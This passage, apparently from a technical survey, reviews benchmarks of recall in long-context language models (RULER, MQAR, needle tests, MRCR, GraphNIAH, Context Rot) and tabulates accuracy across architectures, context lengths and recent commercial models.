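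The tests most often used for recall in complete language models come from RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks that Hsieh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its easiest needle test hides a number among repetitions of a filler sentence. Brösamle's softmax model was almost perfect up to 16,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet failed at long contexts, although remembering one number takes very little memory. LEMA has an unusual advantage in this test because its memory stops changing after a few repetitions of the filler sentence, so further repetitions don't affect its answer. On harder RULER tasks, both LEMA and Gated DeltaNet were seldom right, though Gated DeltaNet was right more often than LEMA.

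Older results are less tidy. Huang tested three models with 2.7 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with a context of 2,048 tokens. These are average accuracies over the RULER tasks:

| Length | Mamba-2 | Mamba-2 with attention layers | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38.5% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| 2,048 | 32.9% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| 4,096 | 13.0% | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| 16,384 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

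Within the training length, the transformer led by four to eight points. MQAR would predict this order, but with a much larger margin. Beyond the training length, the transformer's performance collapsed and the MQAR ranking no longer predicted the results. In a single-needle test at 2,048 tokens, Mamba-2 scored 43 per cent, the transformer 36 per cent and the hybrid 35 per cent. All three scores are low, so general weakness at following the prompt may have mattered more than memory.

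Looking up a number in a phone book is perhaps the closest thing to MQAR in ordinary language, with names as keys and numbers as values. Yarden and colleagues found that performance declined as the phone book grew. The decline came mainly from recognising the right entry too late, not from a full memory. Similar declines on the phone book task and MQAR can therefore have different causes.

One can also test the proxy by making a model better at copying and seeing whether retrieval improves. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) did this by adding a head designed for copying from the context. With 1.7 billion parameters, these models did 7.5 points better than ordinary ones on synthetic long-context tasks and 4.1 points better on LongBench, a set of more realistic ones. In a test with a single needle in up to 64,000 tokens, the gain depended heavily on the architecture:

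| Type of model | Ordinary | With the copying head |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Hybrid, three to one | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Sliding window of 256 tokens | 14.3% | 99.4% |

Better copying seems to improve retrieval in general, though less on realistic tasks than on synthetic ones. The needle results exaggerate the benefit because the task requires little more than copying seven digits.

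Testing language models directly on MQAR avoids some of these doubts, but the data needs careful design. *HLA* (2026) tested language models on MQAR at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In preliminary experiments, the models scored well through unintended shortcuts in data built the obvious way, so the final version drew from a much larger set of possible sequences.

### Retrieval in current long-context models

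Finding a single needle is now a weak test, even for models that are a couple of years old. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) includes RULER results for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 transformer, with 128,000 tokens of context. With ordinary attention, the model found a single needle in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the test. It scored 87 per cent with a few needles that had different keys. Accuracy fell to 59 and 53 per cent in the two hardest versions, where the whole haystack consists of other key-value pairs. Each task had only 100 examples, so each figure could easily be off by several points, but the drop is too large to be chance.

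These tests all had the same length but varied the number of tokens that looked like possible answers, or in MQAR terms, the load. Attention has no fixed limit on load, so this model's failures are more likely to come from choosing the wrong match among thousands of similar ones.

For the newest models, developers usually report an eight-needle test called MRCR. A long conversation contains the same request eight times, such as a request for a poem on a certain subject, with a different reply each time. The model must reproduce one particular reply, such as the third, so it must keep track of the order of the replies as well as match the request. MQAR normally gives each key one value, so it doesn't require keeping track of order.

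The scores below come from three sources. Google DeepMind's page *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives the figures for that model, and the programmer Simon Willison's weblog gives those for GPT-6 Astra. The other three are from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a blog post from March 2026.

| Model | Context length in tokens | Eight-needle score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 256,000 to 512,000 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |
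| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 128,000 (average) | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 million | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |

OpenAI's score near a million tokens rose from 36.6 per cent with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to 96.3 per cent with GPT-6 Astra later that year, so a steep decline with length is evidently not inevitable in this test. The ranking of models from different companies is less certain, because Google DeepMind uses its own version of the test. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) had already found that published scores were often not comparable because developers used different versions. The scores also can't show how attention compares with its alternatives, because the models also differ in size and training.

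Developers may soon need harder tests. *LEAPS* (2026) argues that MRCR and two other popular long-context benchmarks test only recall, even though they look quite different. *LEAPS* is meant to test whether a model can learn patterns from a long input and keep track of changes in it.

A recall test can be made harder without being made longer. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models read 300 records and had to find a fact in one of them. Accuracy dropped when the other records had the same format and contained plausible alternative answers, even though the right record was still there. Surprisingly, this lowered accuracy more than giving the other records names similar to the right record's name. However, the names were not very similar, and over a third of the calls to one of the models failed, so the result needs repeating.

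Other tests require several lookups in a row. *GraphNIAH* (2026) hides real-world networks in long texts and tests models on questions they can answer only by combining connections. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71 per cent at 200,000 tokens and 60 per cent at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38 and 44 per cent. Neither change with length was statistically significant, and the type of filler made no clear difference. Most of the errors already occurred at the shortest length, so they probably have more to do with combining the facts than with the distance between them.

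Input length can still matter on simpler tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even when they only had to reproduce a list of repeated words. These models are older than those in the eight-needle table, some of which may well do better.
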